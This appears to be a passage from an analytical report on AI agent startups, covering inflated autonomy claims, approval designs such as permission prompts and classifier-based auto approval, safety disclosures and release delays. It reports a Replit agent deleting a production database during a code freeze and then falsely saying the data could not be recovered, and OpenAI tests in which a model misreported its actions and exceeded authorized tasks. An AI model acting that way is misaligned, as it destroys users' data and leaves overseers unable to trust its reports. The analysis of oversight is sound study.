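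The SEC's earlier AI cases rarely involved agents. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. Kubient sold software that was supposed to detect fraudulent views of online advertisements, and the SEC alleged that the company's chief executive had made up results for the software. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. A guilty plea establishes more than a settlement without an admission, and Saniger has neither settled nor pleaded guilty.

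The law also affects which exaggerations come to light. The SEC sued Saniger under rules about selling shares, so its complaint is mostly about what he told investors, with little about what he told shoppers. Such enforcement cases will show founders exaggerating to investors even if founders exaggerate to customers just as much. They therefore can't provide the comparison between fundraising material and customer documents that would help identify investor pressure.

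### Why exposed failures don't give a rate

Reporters and skeptical engineers don't choose companies at random either. TechCrunch had complaints from former startup employees, and Answer.AI tested Devin because it was one of the most heavily promoted AI products of 2024. Samples chosen this way can make false claims look more common than they are while leaving most of them undiscovered. Suppose 1,000 startups claim that their agents work alone, and 100 of the claims are false. If reporters follow up complaints about 40 of these startups and find false claims at 30, their readers will see false claims at 75 percent of the companies investigated, although the true rate is 10 percent. The reporters will also miss the other 70 false claims.

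A random sample would be more informative. A researcher could list every startup that advertised a fully autonomous agent in a given year, pick 50 at random, buy their products and test each one on the kind of work its seller advertises. The researcher would also need to know whether the seller's staff were helping, since the Nate case suggests that a trial purchase can't detect this. If the sample included startups that took no venture money, the researcher could also see whether funded companies exaggerate more.

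Such a study would have to separate fraud from optimism. When the fund asked Saniger about the failure rate "today", he allegedly gave a number that he knew, or should have known, was false. Sukkar's promise that each new digital worker would replace 11 employees was a prediction, so it could be wrong without being a lie. Cognition called Devin fully autonomous, but it also published a score from which careful readers could see that it wasn't.

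Optimism matters more than fraud for understanding the effects of venture incentives. Few founders will risk prison for a higher valuation, but almost any founder can describe a product planned for next year as if it already existed. If investors reward that habit, it could affect hundreds of companies that prosecutors and reporters will never have a reason to investigate.

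## Oversight, incidents and the timing of releases

An exaggerated claim about autonomy does less harm if someone can stop the agent before its mistakes reach a customer. Sellers decide how easy the agent is to stop when they design the product's approval steps, and how much testing to do when they set its release date. Investors could influence both decisions, but so could users who dislike interruptions and rivals who might launch sooner.

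### Four forms of approval

A product can ask a person to approve each action, approve a plan, or review the finished work. It can also leave the approvals to software. In the shoe shop, each form would let the support worker catch different mistakes:

| Form of approval | What the worker sees | What she can catch | What can get past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Every payment and message before it goes out | A wrong amount or recipient | Anything she approves out of habit |
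| A plan | The intended steps, before the agent starts | A refund for a customer who wanted an exchange | Errors in carrying out the plan |
| Review afterwards | The finished case | Mistakes that she can still correct | Money already paid to a stranger |
| Automatic approval | Only the cases that the software refers to her | Errors in those cases | Anything the software wrongly allows |

A user who approves a vaguely worded plan may not know what the agent will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete the versions on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Someone who had approved a plan with the same wording would have had no warning of this.

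Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is suitable when people can undo it. A developer can inspect an agent's changes to a file and restore the earlier version. But the same incident log includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, which a later review can't reverse.

Sellers can also restrict what an agent can reach, whether or not anyone is watching it. A sandbox, for example, isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer and the network. Anthropic considers its sandbox safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

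### Why frequent prompts stop working

Claude Code originally asked users about each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this was safe but meant that a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users accepted 93 percent of the prompts according to the company's earlier account, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

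High approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

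Habit would produce that decline, but differences between the testers could also explain part of it, if those who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer protecting her own company's data would probably catch more than 13.6 percent, though she too might grow careless after fifty prompts.

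Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. The difference suggests that people read plans, which appear once and in ordinary language, more carefully than single commands. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent isn't a rate of errors caught.

Many users had already weakened the checks themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The product still required approval for each action by default, but in these sessions it had much more autonomy. These users were only trying to get through their own work, so investors' hopes of capturing wage budgets don't explain their behavior.

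### When software does the approving

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Reading files, searching them and making edits within the project need no check. A separate language model, the classifier, checks all other actions. It first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, it runs a longer check before the decision is final.

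The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the result. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product prompts the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and their agents. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

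If ten of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, a person would stop one or two of them at the rate in the experiment. The classifier would stop about eight, but would also block about 40 harmless commands. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent can try something else. A person who caught nine of the ten would do better than the classifier, but would have to read all 10,000 commands.

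Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from the experiment, and it blocked 89.0 percent. People caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding a human approver of this kind would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 percent.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses automatic approval for all his own coding but checks each action when the work affects other teams. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well users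 review them.

Anthropic designed the product, paid for the experiment and benefits when agents run longer. It also stopped charging these users for the classifier's work and now covers the cost itself. The charge might have discouraged them from using the check. Despite its headline results, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

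These results make investor pressure harder to detect. A startup that removes an approval button may be replacing a check that nobody performs with one that works better. Another may keep the button to reassure buyers, knowing that the buyers' staff will click it without checking. The number of approvals a product requires is therefore weak evidence of its maker's attitude to safety.

### What agent developers disclose

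Few sellers publish enough for a buyer to judge their safety checks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered public information about 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its guardrails, internal test results and testing by outsiders, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents.

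Only four agents had a safety document covering the agent itself. Testing the underlying model can't fill this gap, because much of an agent's behavior depends on its tools, its memory and the permissions its developer grants. The year before, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do and little about managing risk. In the newer edition, information about performance was scarce too, with benchmark results for only nine of the 30 agents.

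The Index also reports that developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. It found no documented way to stop four others that could run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can stop all of its agents at once but not one individually.

One product can also offer very different amounts of oversight. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn that off. An agent that starts automatically when a record changes can then run in the background without approval, so HubSpot could truthfully advertise either the approvals or the autonomy.

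Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, and only four of the developers they contacted gave substantive comments. The 13 business platforms had the most gaps, with no information for 66 percent of their safety entries. They include products from IBM and Salesforce as well as startups, so venture funding alone can't explain the gaps. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, and its developer, Anthropic, has raised billions from investors.

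The Index is also a poor sample of the startups that promised to replace workers. It covers only general-purpose agents that were popular or came from a valuable or prominent company. A startup that sold an agent only for legal work or insurance claims would not qualify.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out the startup Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain instructions. NDTV describes the project as a 12-day coding experiment. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, meaning the agent was to make no further changes. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the application's live data.

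When Lemkin asked the agent whether he could restore the data, it replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

The agent also produced an explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can generate such a sentence without any record of why it ran the command, so the explanation isn't evidence of the cause. The false statement about recovery was more serious, because reviewing an incident depends on accurate information about what happened, and a less persistent customer might have given up on data that was still there.

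The product lacked two important safeguards. The agent could reach live data during development work, and the freeze was evidently an instruction that the software didn't enforce. Requiring Lemkin's approval before the deletion might have helped if he had read the prompt, but after a long session he might have approved it like all the others.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within two days that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. His team had worked through the weekend and begun to separate development and production databases automatically. The Stack quotes him as saying staging environments, where developers can try changes before they affect live data, were also on the way. He pointed to a one-click restore from backups and promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. He also offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

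Most of these changes limit the damage an agent can do when nobody is paying attention. Separate databases would protect a customer who approves every prompt without reading it. Replit started introducing the separation in a weekend, which suggests that it had lacked the safeguard more because of its priorities than because of technical difficulty. A company hurrying to win a market might leave out such a safeguard, but so might one that hadn't expected an agent to disobey a freeze. The incident therefore can't show whether investors contributed to the omission.

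### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that some agents should not be built. It ranks systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use, and then also which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. Each higher level gives the model more of the decisions that a developer or user would otherwise make.

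They then argue that risk grows as people give up control. An inaccurate model that only writes text produces a wrong sentence. If it has tools, it can choose the wrong tool, and over many steps one error can cause others. Below the top level of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a security hole its developers never anticipated.

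Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. But they find no clear benefit in giving up human control completely, and they think partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They therefore conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

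Their definition covers different products from the ones that sellers call fully autonomous. A refund agent that can only look up orders, pay refunds and send replies would fall below the top level, even if it handled every case without supervision. A coding agent could reach the top level if it wrote and ran its own programs outside set limits. Their conclusion therefore doesn't directly apply to the autopilots that Sequoia recommended, though their argument about rising risk still does.

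The argument rests on examples and a review of products and research, not on measured rates of harm, and it assumes that the control people keep is real. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's 93 percent approval rate as evidence that the human in the loop isn't working as designed. If so, nominal supervision can be worse than autonomy within firm limits, because a company that trusts an approval button may not build other safeguards.

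Suppose a worker is asked to approve 10,000 refunds, and ten of them are for more than the customer paid. If she were as inattentive as the testers, she would stop one or two. A rule that blocks any refund above the original price would stop all ten without anyone's approval. But the rule wouldn't stop a refund of the correct amount to the wrong person, and it couldn't distinguish damage from wear in a customer's photograph.

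Mitchell and colleagues also call for clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent. The disagreement is about whether an agent within good boundaries still needs human oversight. It probably doesn't if the seller can list the serious mistakes in advance and block them. Fixed limits are much less useful when a mistake depends on what the customer meant. Anthropic's classifier had the same weakness, since it mostly failed by misjudging what the user had permitted. A person is useful in these cases if the product prompts her rarely enough that she pays attention.

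### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

A company can also protect its customers by delaying a release. Model developers have published more about these decisions than most startups have, because some developers wrote policies on when they would stop.

Anthropic promised in its earlier policies to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise and made a pause depend partly on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

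The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also lists commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

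This is the same reasoning as in the launch game, where a company does worst if it alone waits. It also suits a company that earns money by releasing models. The argument holds only if Anthropic, by staying at the front, reduces the danger from other companies by more than its own models add, which outsiders can't easily check. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but doesn't seem wrong, and that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

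The policy is unusually direct evidence that competition affects decisions about safety, because the company says so itself. However, it covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and sabotage, not everyday agent errors such as paying the wrong refund. It also doesn't show that investors asked for the change.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Seven months later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI provided evidence in the other direction when it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the authorized task without first checking with the user.

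The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent that stops too early leaves work for people to finish, but one that never stops may use a service without permission. A seller who promises to do the whole job has a reason to favor persistence, and benchmarks that count only finished tasks also reward it.

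The decision came in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside systems. Those incidents arose in testing and aren't evidence about how startups market their agents. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. On October 23 it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

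On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. It also said that the model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets, but an agent that does so can still open files it has no permission to use.

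The cancellation shows that a company facing fierce competition can hold back a finished model because of its own safety tests. But the delay was short, and customers could keep using the previous Astra model. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since a model that misreports its own work could drive away the businesses it wanted as customers. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its investors may have preferred a late release to another public failure, so investor pressure could favor caution as well as speed.

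Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying interviews by Axios, reported on November 24 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models might never reach the public. OpenAI said its safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen security. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released another model for everyday conversation on November 23.

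### What a delay costs a startup

A startup can make its boldest claim about a product long before most customers can test it, as Cognition did nine months before it opened Devin to everyone. The announcement can attract investors and engineers immediately, while a waiting list limits how many customers an unreliable agent can harm. Venture incentives may therefore affect when a startup makes the claim more than when it releases the product.

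A company can also release an agent but restrict its riskiest capabilities. Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held off on launching agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. By the end of that year, according to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent could shop for customers but needed their approval at checkout. Requiring approval at the step where a mistake would be expensive let OpenAI launch the agent before it could be trusted with money.

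The record from OpenAI and Anthropic shows that competition affects release decisions, but it isn't enough to distinguish the effect of rivalry from that of venture pressure. Both companies compete for customers, engineers and investors at once, and a successful launch helps with all three. A public company with no venture investors, such as Google, has many of the same reasons to release products quickly.

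The laboratories also differ from typical startups because they make their own models, sell many products and can raise enormous sums after a bad month. A small company is much less able to delay a release. If it has ten months of cash and delays its only product by two months to add approvals, it spends a fifth of its remaining money before it has any sales to show the next investor.
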